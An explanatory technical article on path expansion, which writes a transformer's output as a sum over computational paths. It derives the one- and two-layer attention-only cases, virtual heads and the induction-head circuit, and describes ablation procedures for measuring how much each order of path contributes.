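# Path expansion: writing a transformer's output as a sum over computational paths

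## What it means to write a transformer's output as a sum of paths

Path expansion rewrites the output of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, as a sum. Each term is the contribution of one path from an input token, through some of the network's layers, to the output. The terms add up to the output exactly under some conditions and only approximately under others.

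Path expansion is a method in mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named the method in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and used it to analyse one- and two-layer models, but they did not claim that the underlying mathematics was new. Veit, Wilber and Belongie had already taken a similar approach to image-recognition networks, describing them as collections of paths in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016).

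### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) works through a version of GPT-2 that has 12 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum input length of 1,024 tokens. The model's first step is the embedding, in which a matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers.

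That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every later component takes the stream as input and adds its output back in. These additions are the only changes to the stream, so its final value at any position is the embedding plus everything the components have added. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) identifies this as the property that after-the-fact interpretation of transformers generally relies on, because one can examine each contribution as a separate vector.

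The components are of two kinds. Attention heads, of which this GPT-2 has 12 in each layer, move information between positions. For each position a head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones that add up to one. Leaving out a constant factor and writing x_j for the stream at position j, the head adds the following to the stream at position i:

Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where A_i = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_QK x_j)

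The QK matrix, W_QK, is the product of the head's query and key matrices. It determines where the head attends by scoring each pair of positions, and softmax turns those scores into weights. The OV matrix, W_OV, is the product of the output and value matrices and determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. In standard descriptions, a layer stacks the results of all its heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals running the heads separately and adding their outputs, so each head can be treated as a separate component.

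The other kind of component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, four times as long in GPT-2, and applies a nonlinear function called GELU to every entry. A second matrix then returns the result to the original length. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an account of attention alone leaves out most of them.

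Before a layer uses the stream, layer normalization subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights, and adds a learned bias. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the stream into logits, one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts is its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. When the loss falls by 0.1 nats, the geometric mean of the right token's probability rises by about a tenth.

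A model with no layers consists of the embedding followed by the unembedding, W_U W_E. Its output depends only on the current token, so at best it can learn how often one token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The same product appears in the expansion of every larger transformer as the term for the direct path, which runs from the embedding to the unembedding and skips the layers between them.

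### Two blocks, four paths

Take a network with two residual blocks, a and b, and let x be the embedding. The first block leaves x + a(x) in the stream. The second adds its response to that whole:

x + a(x) + b(x + a(x))

This holds for any two functions. The trouble is in the last term, where b receives the embedding and the first block's output already mixed together. If b is linear, its response to a sum is the sum of its responses to the parts, and the term splits:

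b(x + a(x)) = b(x) + b(a(x))

Now there are four terms. Written as a product of layers, with 1 for skipping a block and ba for a followed by b, the same calculation is

(1 + b)(1 + a) = 1 + a + b + ba

The block b must be linear so that we can split its output into one term for each part of its input. The first block can be any function, because its input has only one part. The unembedding must also be linear, which it is because it is a matrix.

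Suppose x is 1, a multiplies by 2 and b multiplies by 3. The network's output is (1 + 3)(1 + 2) = 12, which is the sum of the four paths' contributions, 1, 2, 3 and 6. The split fails if a instead multiplies by −2 and b is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Applying b to the sum 1 − 2 gives 0, but applying it to 1 and −2 separately gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1.

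A path is one route from an input token to the output. At each layer, it either passes through a component or skips it along the residual stream. Its path term is the part of the output that the expansion assigns to it. The order of a path is the number of attention heads on it (we note where a study also counts other components). In the two-block example, if both blocks are heads, the direct path has order zero, a and b have order one, and ba has order two. A path through a transformer also has a token position at every step. It stays at the same position when it skips a head, and only a head can move it to another.

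Veit and colleagues label each path with a string of zeros and ones, one digit per block, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. But their networks contain ReLUs, and their formula for three blocks stays nested, with later functions applied to sums of earlier terms. The 2ⁿ figure therefore counts the routes data can take through the network, and the output need not split into a separate contribution from each route. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that unrolling a network with L nonlinear blocks gives a sum of only L + 1 terms, the embedding and one output per block, whereas a linear network of the same depth splits into 2ᴸ terms.

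In a transformer's computation graph, the components are nodes, an edge is a direct connection between two nodes, and a path is a chain of edges. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so any component can feed any later one, even one many layers further on. Elhage and colleagues call the strength of such a connection a virtual weight, which is the product of the earlier component's output matrix and the later one's input matrix.

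*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a network with two attention blocks and two MLPs. It lists 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 edges, because each node receives input from everything before it. Splitting attention into its query, key and value parts raises the number to 23, so the edge count depends on how finely one divides the network. The same four blocks allow 2⁴ = 16 paths, about as many as there are edges, but the number of paths grows much faster as blocks are added. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks (12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers), which give 325 edges and 16,777,216 paths before one separates the heads.

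### Freezing the attention patterns

An attention head is nonlinear only because of its attention pattern A. The residual stream enters the head's formula three times, twice in the scores that produce A and once as the vectors that A moves between positions. Multiplying the residual stream by itself in the scores is nonlinear, and so is the softmax that follows. For a given A, the head multiplies by W_OV and takes a weighted sum over positions, both of which are linear.

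Elhage and colleagues explain frozen attention by imagining two runs of the model on the same text. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses those recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. The output is unchanged, but each head is now a fixed matrix acting on the stack of stream vectors. The embedding and unembedding are matrices too. So with the patterns fixed, and ignoring normalization, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of the tokens (each token being a vector with a one in its own place and zeros elsewhere). Each layer's output for a sum of inputs is the sum of its outputs for each input, so the expansion into paths is exact.

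The linear function applies only to the text whose attention patterns were frozen. If one swaps a token and keeps the old patterns, the result may differ from the model's, because the new token could change where the heads attend. The sum also doesn't explain the patterns themselves. An early head may matter mainly because its output affects where a later head attends, and a sum over frozen paths has no term for that influence. Explaining it requires a separate expansion of the attention scores.

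Two obstacles make it hard to write a full transformer as an exact sum over paths. Attention patterns depend on the input, which freezing them solves for only one text at a time. MLP layers are nonlinear even when every attention pattern is fixed, and there is no equally simple fix for them. One option is to approximate each block using its derivatives. Dherin and Munn (2025) do this in *On residual network depth* and find that the term for block a followed by block b becomes the derivative of b, taken at the embedding, applied to a(x), instead of b(a(x)). Later terms involve higher derivatives, which are much harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues use a related approximation and keep a remainder for whatever the paths miss. They warn that in general this remainder does not vanish, however many derivatives one includes.

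Layer normalization is a smaller problem. Subtracting the average is linear, and one can fold the learned weights and bias into the neighbouring matrices. Only the division by the standard deviation depends on the input, and it scales the whole vector by a single number, which researchers usually record and hold fixed. Elhage and colleagues describe this scaling as a variable reweighting of all the paths through that normalization, which makes it hard to compare the sizes of paths through different sets of layers.

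### What one can ask of the sum

Three questions about an expansion are easy to confuse but can have different answers: whether the sum exactly equals the output, whether a few of its terms are enough to approximate the output, and whether each term means anything by itself.

Whether a path expansion is exact depends on the architecture and on what has been frozen, and can be determined by algebra without experiments. A related property is completeness, which means that the contributions assigned to all paths add up exactly to the output, or to the change in the output that one wants to explain. Completeness is a weak requirement, because any approximation meets it if one adds a term for the remainder.

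Whether a few terms suffice is an empirical question, and Taylor says the same of the hope that low-order terms account for most of the output. One reason he gives for the hope is that a head in GPT-2 writes into only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so heads in different layers can use different dimensions. But he also points out that the twelve heads in a layer together fill all 768, so some heads in successive layers must interact unless their contributions are small. Faithfulness is the degree to which an account built from chosen paths reproduces what the full model computes, and a complete decomposition doesn't guarantee it. Suppose three paths contribute +9, −8 and +1 to a logit. They sum to the model's actual value of 2, so the decomposition is complete, but an account that keeps only the largest term gives 9.

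The standard tool for such measurements is ablation, which means removing a component, edge or path term, or replacing its value, to see how much the output or the loss changes. The replacement may be zero, an average over many texts, or the value from a different prompt. Ablating a component is simple because the model computes its output explicitly, so it can be overwritten. But this removes every path through the component at once, which is half of all paths in Veit and colleagues' analysis, and changes what all the later layers receive. Path patching is narrower because it replaces the signal only along chosen edges or paths. A single path term is harder still to remove because it is a term in the expanded equation that the running model never computes separately.

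The interpretation of an ablation depends on what its effect is compared with. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) distinguish necessity, where removing a set of components damages performance, from sufficiency, where the set alone reproduces the behaviour. Sufficiency is close to faithfulness as defined here. Because removing almost any component reduces a network's capacity somewhat, they compare the damage with the effect of removing a random set of the same size and make-up.

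The meaning of the path terms is the least settled question. Elhage and colleagues claim that each path term in a one-layer attention-only model can be studied separately, but they add that a head may have a weight of zero because another head already does the same job. In that case the term is exact but is little evidence of what the head could do. In larger models, Li and Subramani extracted sets of important heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models and found that ablating a task's own set hurt that task only slightly more than ablating another task's set. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one way of choosing the sets and 5.4 with another. They ablated whole components, and a path through several components might well be more specific than any one of them. Still, a large effect under ablation is poor evidence that a term has one job of its own.

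## One- and two-layer attention-only transformers: deriving the sum

Elhage and colleagues derived the expansion for models with attention layers but no MLPs. Most of these models have 12 heads per layer, each 64 dimensions wide, and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. These models add position information only to the queries and keys, so position can affect where a head attends, but the OV matrices move only information about tokens. The derivation ignores biases and layer normalization.

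### One layer

For a given attention pattern A, Elhage and colleagues write the operation of a head, Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, as A ⊗ W_OV. The matrix on the left of ⊗ mixes positions, and the matrix on the right acts on the vector at each position. The notation is convenient because of a rule that Menon (2025), in *Some Structures in Transformer Architectures*, proves from the definition:

(A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = AC ⊗ BD

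Applying C ⊗ D and then A ⊗ B is the same as mixing positions once with AC and transforming each vector once with BD.

A head is a product of three such operations. The value matrix acts on every vector (Id ⊗ W_V, where Id is the identity matrix), the attention pattern mixes positions (A ⊗ Id), and the output matrix acts on each result (Id ⊗ W_O). By the rule, their product is A ⊗ W_O W_V, or A ⊗ W_OV.

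Together with the residual stream, an attention layer is Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h. The embedding and unembedding don't mix positions. The one-layer model T is therefore a product of three factors, of which the rightmost acts first:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) (Id ⊗ W_E)

Multiplying out the brackets gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E

Expanding the product, which has one factor per layer, gives a sum with one term per path. For a one-layer model with 12 heads, the sum has 13 terms, one for the direct path and one for each head.

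The matrix W_U W_OV W_E in a head's term has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the change in one possible next token's logit when the head attends fully to a given token. A second matrix of the same size, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, contains a score for every pair of a current token and an earlier one. These scores, together with some terms for position, determine A. Elhage and colleagues call the first matrix the OV circuit and the second the QK circuit.

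Read together, the tables describe skip-trigrams, which are patterns of three tokens: a source earlier in the text, the current token, and the next token that the head makes more or less likely. In one example, a head attends from words such as "are" and "looks" back to "perfect" and raises the logits of "perfect" and "super", so "perfect" early in a text makes "looks super" more likely later. Most of the patterns found were copying of this sort, where attending to a token makes that token or a similar one more likely. Some of this copying reflects how tokenizers split words. " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, but "Ralph" without it becomes "R" and "alph", and some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

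We can also predict a kind of mistake from the form of a head's term. The QK table depends on the source and current tokens, and the OV table depends on the source and next tokens, so neither depends on all three. Suppose a head with "keep" as its source raises the logit of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at". Its OV entries for "keep" are the same wherever the head attends from, so it must also raise "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in the weights of their one-layer models, but did not measure how much they increase the loss.

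### What "fully understood" meant

Elhage and colleagues say, with qualifications, that this amounts to fully understanding the one-layer model. They compare it to understanding a giant linear regression from its weights, or a large database by knowing how to query it. Every parameter now has a meaning in terms of tokens, and no unknown algorithm is left. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each expanded matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, far more than anyone can keep in mind.

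The expansion is much larger than the original model. A one-layer model with 12 heads of the usual size has about 79 million parameters, nearly all of them in the embedding and unembedding. Written out in full, its 12 OV tables, 12 QK tables and direct path have over 60 billion entries. These entries are far from independent, since each head's tables have rank 64 at most. Elhage and colleagues hoped that some matrix decomposition would summarize them well, but had not found one they were satisfied with.

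"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives an imperfect summary of copying based on eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that the matrix only scales some combination of tokens by a positive number, so the tokens in that combination raise their own logits, or at least each other's. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In one of the paper's models, 10 of the 12 heads had OV circuits with strongly positive eigenvalues, which matched a direct reading of the tables. The paper notes that this only shows copying on average, because a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to.

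Scores in the QK tables are comparable only between possible source tokens for the same current token. Adding a constant to all of a softmax's inputs leaves its weights unchanged, so if one current token has a score of 5 and another has a score of 3, we can't tell from those scores which of them attends more strongly.

So "fully understood" refers to the form of the computation. It doesn't mean that a person could look at the tables and predict the model's output on a new text without doing the arithmetic.

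### Two layers

A second attention layer adds one more factor to the product. Let h stand for a head in the first layer and g for a head in the second:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ_g A^g ⊗ W_OV^g) (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) (Id ⊗ W_E)

Multiplying out gives three groups of terms:

| Terms | Form | Number with 12 heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | Id ⊗ W_U W_E | 1 |
| Single heads, from either layer | A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E | 24 |
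| Virtual heads, one for each pair | A^g A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^g W_OV^h W_E | 144 |

With two layers of 12 heads each, the sum has 169 terms (13 × 13), because a path can either skip each layer or go through one of its heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the smallest two-layer case, with one head per layer, which has four terms. The primer writes vectors as rows, so its matrices appear in the opposite order. Elhage and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues with an earlier derivation of the same structure.

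The first two groups have the same form as the terms of the one-layer model. A second-layer head has a term in which it reads the token embeddings directly, but the full model, including the first layer, still computes the head's attention pattern A^g.

The third group is new. When head h moves information from one position to another and head g then moves it again, their combined effect has the same form as that of a single head. Its attention pattern is A^g A^h and its OV matrix is W_OV^g W_OV^h, so Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads in their models but no single head that attended two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already provide whatever useful information such a head would. Composition could also produce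 attention patterns that are hard for a single head, such as attending to the subject of the previous clause.

There are also many virtual heads. The number of ordinary heads grows linearly with the number of layers, while the number of pairs grows quadratically and the number of triples cubically. Elhage and colleagues point out that an ordinary head uses 64 dimensions and a whole attention pattern even when it moves only a little information, such as the tense of a nearby verb. In principle, virtual heads could move many such small pieces of information without adding parameters.

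### The sum in numbers

The two-layer formula is easy to check on a model in which every vector is a single number. Let there be two tokens with embeddings x = (2, 1), one head per layer, and an unembedding that multiplies by 1. The attention patterns are frozen:

- Head 1 has an OV weight of 0.5, and both positions attend to position 1.
- Head 2 has an OV weight of −0.4. Position 1 attends to itself, and position 2 attends equally to both positions.

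These are the four terms for the output at position 2:

| Path | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 |
| Head 1 | 0.5 × 2 | 1 |
| Head 2 | −0.4 × (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) | −0.6 |
| Head 1, then head 2 | −0.4 × 0.5 × 2 | −0.4 |

They add up to 1.0. The last row uses the product of the two attention patterns. Head 2 attends to both positions, but head 1 has written information from position 1 into both, so the virtual head attends only to position 1.

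Running the model layer by layer gives the same answer. After the first layer, the stream holds 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 at position 1 and 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 at position 2. The second layer then adds −0.4 × (½ × 3 + ½ × 2) = −1 at position 2, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1.0.

We can split the terms further by token position. Head 2's contribution of −0.6 consists of −0.4 from the first token and −0.2 from the second. The virtual head's −0.4 comes from two routes that both start at position 1 and contribute −0.2 each. In one, the information is still at position 1 when head 2 reads it, and in the other, head 1 has already moved it to position 2. In the total of 169 terms for a full-sized model, all such routes through the same heads count as one term.

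The coefficients of the paths that start from the first token sum to 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1, and those of the paths that start from the second sum to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With these attention patterns fixed, the output at position 2 is therefore 0.1 times the first embedding plus 0.8 times the second. The first token's coefficient is small because its three larger contributions partly cancel.

Suppose that head 2 divides its attention equally at position 2 only because of what head 1 wrote, and that without head 1 it would attend to position 2 alone. Deleting head 1 from the running model would then leave 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, whereas deleting the two terms in the table that involve head 1 leaves 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The difference of 0.2 is the effect of head 1 on where head 2 attends, which no term in the table includes.

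### Expanding the attention scores

To recover that effect, Elhage and colleagues expand the attention scores in the same way. A second-layer head scores a current position i against a source position j by computing x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where x is the residual stream after the first layer. This stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the first layer's 12 heads, so the query side (x_i) and the key side (x_j) each have 13 parts, and the score is a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms.

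Each term has the form A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. The first matrix describes how a first-layer head moved information on the query side, the second does the same for the key side, and W compares the results. If the vector t_m stands for the token at position m before embedding, the term adds this to the score:

Σ_m Σ_n (A_q)_im (A_k)_jn t_mᵀ W t_n

The terms fall into four groups, where W_QK belongs to the second-layer head and f and h are heads in the first layer:

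| Where first-layer heads enter | Form | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | Id ⊗ Id ⊗ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E | 1 |
| Query side only | A^f ⊗ Id ⊗ W_Eᵀ (W_OV^f)ᵀ W_QK W_E | 12 |
| Key side only | Id ⊗ A^h ⊗ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^h W_E | 12 |
| Both sides | A^f ⊗ A^h ⊗ W_Eᵀ (W_OV^f)ᵀ W_QK W_OV^h W_E | 144 |

The single term in the first row is the same QK table as in a one-layer model. Elhage and colleagues call it Q-composition when an earlier head's output affects a later head's queries, and K-composition when it affects the keys. They call it V-composition when the later head moves what the earlier head wrote, which produces the virtual heads in the logit expansion. The later head reads the stream through separate matrices for queries, keys and values, so an experimenter can cut one of these connections and leave the other two intact. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification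 in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) does this in a two-layer model trained to complete sentences with the right name.

The expansion of the scores is exact once the first layer's attention patterns are frozen. It can't be continued through the softmax, which doesn't act on each term separately. Suppose a head attends to two positions with equal scores, so that each gets a weight of 0.5. Adding a term of 2 to the first score raises its weight to 0.88. Adding a second term of 2 raises it only to 0.98, although either term alone would raise it from 0.5 to 0.88. There is therefore no unique way to divide the final weight between the two terms.

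Taylor nevertheless expands the whole two-layer model at once. The second layer reads the stream three times, for queries, keys and values, and each time it can read either the embedding or the first layer's output. That gives eight combinations, and the two paths that skip the second layer bring the total to ten kinds of term, before separating the heads. Taylor says this expansion is not strictly true, though he regards the softmax as fairly close to linear. Judging by the numbers above, the linear approximation seems poor for a head that attends almost entirely to one position, as induction heads often do.

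### The term behind induction heads

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. In Taylor's example, the text contains "The quick brown fox" and later "the quick brown", so the model should predict "fox". An induction head at the second "brown" attends to the word that followed the first "brown" and copies it.

A head in the first layer can't do this in general. Its score for a pair of positions depends on the tokens at those two positions and on where they are, and what it needs to know about "fox" is that the token before it was "brown". In a two-layer model, another head can put that information where it is needed:

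1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "fox" attends to "brown" and writes a copy of it into the stream at "fox".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the last "brown" from the token there.
3. The key at "fox" contains the copy of "brown", so it matches the query, and the induction head attends to "fox".
4. The head's OV matrix copies "fox" to the last position and raises its logit.

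Step 3 corresponds to a single term in the expansion of the scores, Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W, where A^prev is the previous-token head's pattern. The Id leaves the query where it is, and A^prev shifts the key by one position. If the previous-token head attends only to the token before, the sum over positions reduces to one product:

t_iᵀ W t_{j−1}

This compares the current token with the token just before the source. If W has large entries where the two tokens are the same, the head attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token.

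None of this appears in the logit expansion, where the induction head's contribution is an ordinary single-head term, A^g ⊗ W_U W_OV^g W_E, which copies whatever the head attends to. The previous-token head affects this term only through A^g, which is a fixed table of numbers once the patterns are frozen. The previous-token head also has its own single-head term and a virtual-head term with each second-layer head, but all of these could be close to zero even if the model depended on the head completely. An analyst who ranked heads by the size of their path terms would then discard it. Elhage and colleagues suspect that gradient-based attribution methods have a similar weakness, because when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change in the scores hardly affects its pattern.

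Taylor checked the algebra by building such a circuit by hand. He took six random vectors of 768 numbers, repeated the sequence three times, and used a fixed previous-token pattern with an identity matrix in place of W. The resulting attention fell on the positions that followed earlier copies of the current vector. This shows that the term alone is enough for induction. In a trained model, the weights also have to keep the other 168 terms in the score from outweighing it.

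Elhage and colleagues looked for the circuit in a trained two-layer model. They fed it a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually follow others would not help, and the suspected induction heads still attended to the right places. They also computed the eigenvalues of each head's OV circuit and of its key-side term with the previous-token head. Both should be strongly positive in an induction head, because it copies tokens through the OV circuit and matches them through the key-side term. All the induction heads had strongly positive values on both. These signs are separate evidence from the large K-composition that first drew attention to the heads, because a large matrix is as likely to have negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

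*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) examines another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. One head looked like a previous-token head, and two looked like induction heads. Treating all paths through the two induction heads as unimportant changed the loss on each token by an average absolute value of 0.702. The model relies on those heads, but we can't tell from this number alone how they find the right position.

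### The correction to the composition figure

Elhage and colleagues had picked out the heads to study with a score for how strongly two heads are connected. For K-composition it is

‖W_QK^g W_OV^h‖ / (‖W_QK^g‖ ‖W_OV^h‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The scores for Q- and V-composition replace W_QK^g with its transpose and with W_OV^g. The score is high when the later head reads from the directions that the earlier one writes to. Their original figure showed a very simple picture, in which the only significant composition was K-composition between one first-layer head, the previous-token head, and a few second-layer heads.

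After publication they found a bug behind this figure. To save time, their code moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other before computing the norm. This preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, let A be a 2 × 2 matrix of zeros except for a 1 in the top right corner, and let B be one with its only 1 in the top left. Then AB has a Frobenius norm of 0, while BA has a norm of 1.

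The code had accidentally measured how much an induction head's query uses the same directions that the previous-token head writes to, which is close to what an induction head does. The figure therefore exaggerated how much the connection between these heads stood out from the others. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition elsewhere. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

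The bug affected no other figure and has no bearing on the expansion itself, but the correction undermines the description of this model as a set of independent skip-trigram heads plus one simple circuit. The correction also fits a remark in the original text that some two-layer models use a head that attends further back than one token, presumably so that the induction head can match more than one token of context. A term A^prev ⊗ A^back ⊗ W would do this, with A^prev bringing the previous token to the query side and A^back bringing the token from two positions before the source to the key side.

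*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks the composition score while a two-layer model trains. It reports that in the later stages, the future induction heads' K-composition with first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads drops. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed the score for every pair of heads in seven models, from GPT-2 small to one with 6.9 billion parameters. If two heads' matrices were randomly oriented relative to each other, the square of the score would average 1 divided by the width of the residual stream, which gives a baseline for each pair. In GPT-2 small, the same previous-token head had the highest K-composition score with all five induction heads, although the score uses only the weights.

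Wang's results also suggest that the two-head circuit is only the core of what larger models use. The strongest connections in GPT-2 small link heads into several groups, and one group of 30 contains all five induction heads. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to predict the second copy of a random sequence from the first. Replacing the outputs of only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and replacing those of random sets of 30 heads from the same layers removed about 2%.

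For V-composition, by contrast, 50–65% of head pairs across the seven models score well below the random baseline, and only 21–32% score well above it. This fits Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that virtual heads are of little use in small models. But the score is weak evidence about any particular virtual head. It ignores where the heads attend and which tokens occur in real text, and two heads that communicate equally well over every dimension of the stream would score exactly at the baseline. It also doesn't show whether 144 small terms add up to something large, which Elhage and colleagues tested by ablating all the virtual heads at once.

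## Leaving out the longer paths in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether the 144 virtual heads matter together by removing them all at once from their two-layer model and measuring the loss. They call this term importance analysis, and it provides evidence separate from the composition scores.

The model never computes these terms separately, so removing them directly would mean running the expanded equations, which would be very slow and get exponentially slower with depth. Elhage and colleagues instead run the ordinary model several times and feed the saved outputs of each run into the next.

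### The procedure

1. Run the model normally and record every attention pattern. All later runs use these patterns.
2. Run it again and save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Record the loss.
3. Run it again and save each head's new output, but add the output that the same head produced in the previous run. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3, which admits paths one head longer each time.

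In step 2, the stream stays equal to the embedding throughout, so the logits contain only the direct path. Heads in both layers read only the embedding, so their saved outputs are the single-head terms before unembedding. Step 3 adds these outputs to the stream, and the logits then consist of the direct path and the 24 single-head terms. In the same run, the second-layer heads read a stream that includes the first layer's outputs, so their new outputs include the virtual heads. The next run adds the virtual heads, which completes the sum. The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the paths added in the later run.

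Including longer paths can make the output less accurate before it becomes exact. In the numerical example from the previous section, the run with zeros outputs 1 at position 2 and saves 1 from head 1 and −0.6 from head 2. The next run adds both saved values to the embedding and outputs 1.4, while head 2 reads the stream values 3 and 2 and produces −1. The last run adds 1 and −1 to the embedding and outputs 1.0, the model's true value. The direct path alone gives the right value only because the single heads' +0.4 and the virtual head's −0.4 cancel.

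### Why each run adds exactly one order

Number the runs from k = 0, the run that adds zeros. With the patterns frozen, the heads of layer l together form a linear map H_l on the stack of stream vectors. If x is the stack of embeddings and o_l(k) is the output that layer l computes in run k, then

o_l(k) = H_l (x + Σ_{m<l} o_m(k−1)), where o_m(−1) = 0

We want to prove that o_l(k) is the sum of all paths that end at a head in layer l and pass through at most k + 1 heads.

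For k = 0, only H_l x remains, which is the sum of the paths through a single head in layer l. Suppose the claim holds for run k − 1. The stream that layer l reads in run k then contains the embedding and every path of up to k heads that ends in an earlier layer. Because H_l is linear, it acts on each of these separately and extends it by one head. This produces every path of at most k + 1 heads that ends in layer l, and produces each only once, because removing the last head from a path leaves exactly one shorter path.

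The final stream in run k is x plus the outputs saved in run k − 1, so it contains exactly the paths through at most k heads. The unembedding is linear, so the logits are also a sum over these paths. No path through L layers has more than L heads, so run L must reproduce the original output, which is a useful check on the code.

For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the procedure takes 14 runs, including the recording run and the final check. Listing the paths would mean evaluating 13¹² terms, or about 23 trillion. The procedure needs few runs because it never separates paths of the same order, so it can't identify which of the 144 virtual heads contributes most.

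The proof also requires freezing layer normalization, but the published steps record only the attention patterns. If the model recomputes the standard deviation in each run, a truncated stream is scaled differently from the full one. The difference between two runs then includes a rescaling of the old paths as well as the contribution of the new ones. Recording the standard deviations along with the patterns, and reusing them in every run, prevents this.

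### The contribution of each order

Elhage and colleagues found that the second-order terms had only a small marginal effect on the loss. They concluded that anyone studying this model should concentrate on the direct path and the single-head terms. When they split the single-head terms by layer, the results suggested focusing on the second-layer heads.

Part of the second layer's measured importance may be due to the first. Because the patterns come from the full model, the induction heads attend to the right places even in the run that stops at order one. The resulting drop in loss counts toward the second layer's importance, although the heads rely on the previous-token head in the first layer to find those places. The order-one run therefore performs much better than a model whose heads could not interact at all. Elhage and colleagues stress that their result rules out only V-composition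 as important. They add that variants of the procedure could isolate Q- or K-composition, for example by recomputing the second layer's patterns with the first layer's outputs removed from the keys.

Other two-layer models can depend heavily on second-order terms. For *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Rabin Adhikari trained a model with one head per layer and no normalization. It is given three names, two of them the same, and has to output the name that occurs only once. Subtracting the first layer's output from the second head's value input lowered accuracy by about 93%. The queries and keys still used the full stream, so the attention pattern stayed the same and the ablation was equivalent to stopping at order one.

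The remaining accuracy of about 7% is far below the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two names. The shorter paths alone usually favour a wrong token, so they don't approximate this model. Information about the earlier names has to move twice, because the first-layer head gathers it at the position of the third name and the second-layer head reads it from there. Removing the first layer's output from the keys eliminated only about 27% of accuracy, compared with about 100% for the queries, and the value connection mattered far more than the key connection. In the paper's abstract, Adhikari nevertheless attributes the composition mainly to queries and keys.

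The task does not require second-order terms, because a one-layer model with two heads also solved it perfectly. Adhikari takes this as a hint that training finds a composed circuit more easily than two separate heads. His model has a vocabulary of eight tokens and learned only this task, so it is weak evidence about how often larger models use virtual heads. But it does show that the second-order effect, which was small in Elhage and colleagues' model, isn't small in all two-layer attention-only transformers.

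### What a small marginal effect can hide

A term's marginal effect on the loss depends on which terms are already present, because the loss is a nonlinear function of the logits. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the direct path gives them equal logits. The single heads raise the correct token's logit by 4, and the virtual heads raise it by 2. Including the virtual heads last lowers the loss from 0.018 to 0.002 nats, while including them before the single heads lowers it from 0.69 to 0.13.

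Elhage and colleagues' procedure always adds the longest paths last. It therefore measures how much worse the model would be without them, but not how much they could predict by themselves. An experimenter can measure the latter from the same runs by subtracting each head's saved output in one run from its output in the next, which isolates the paths of a single order.

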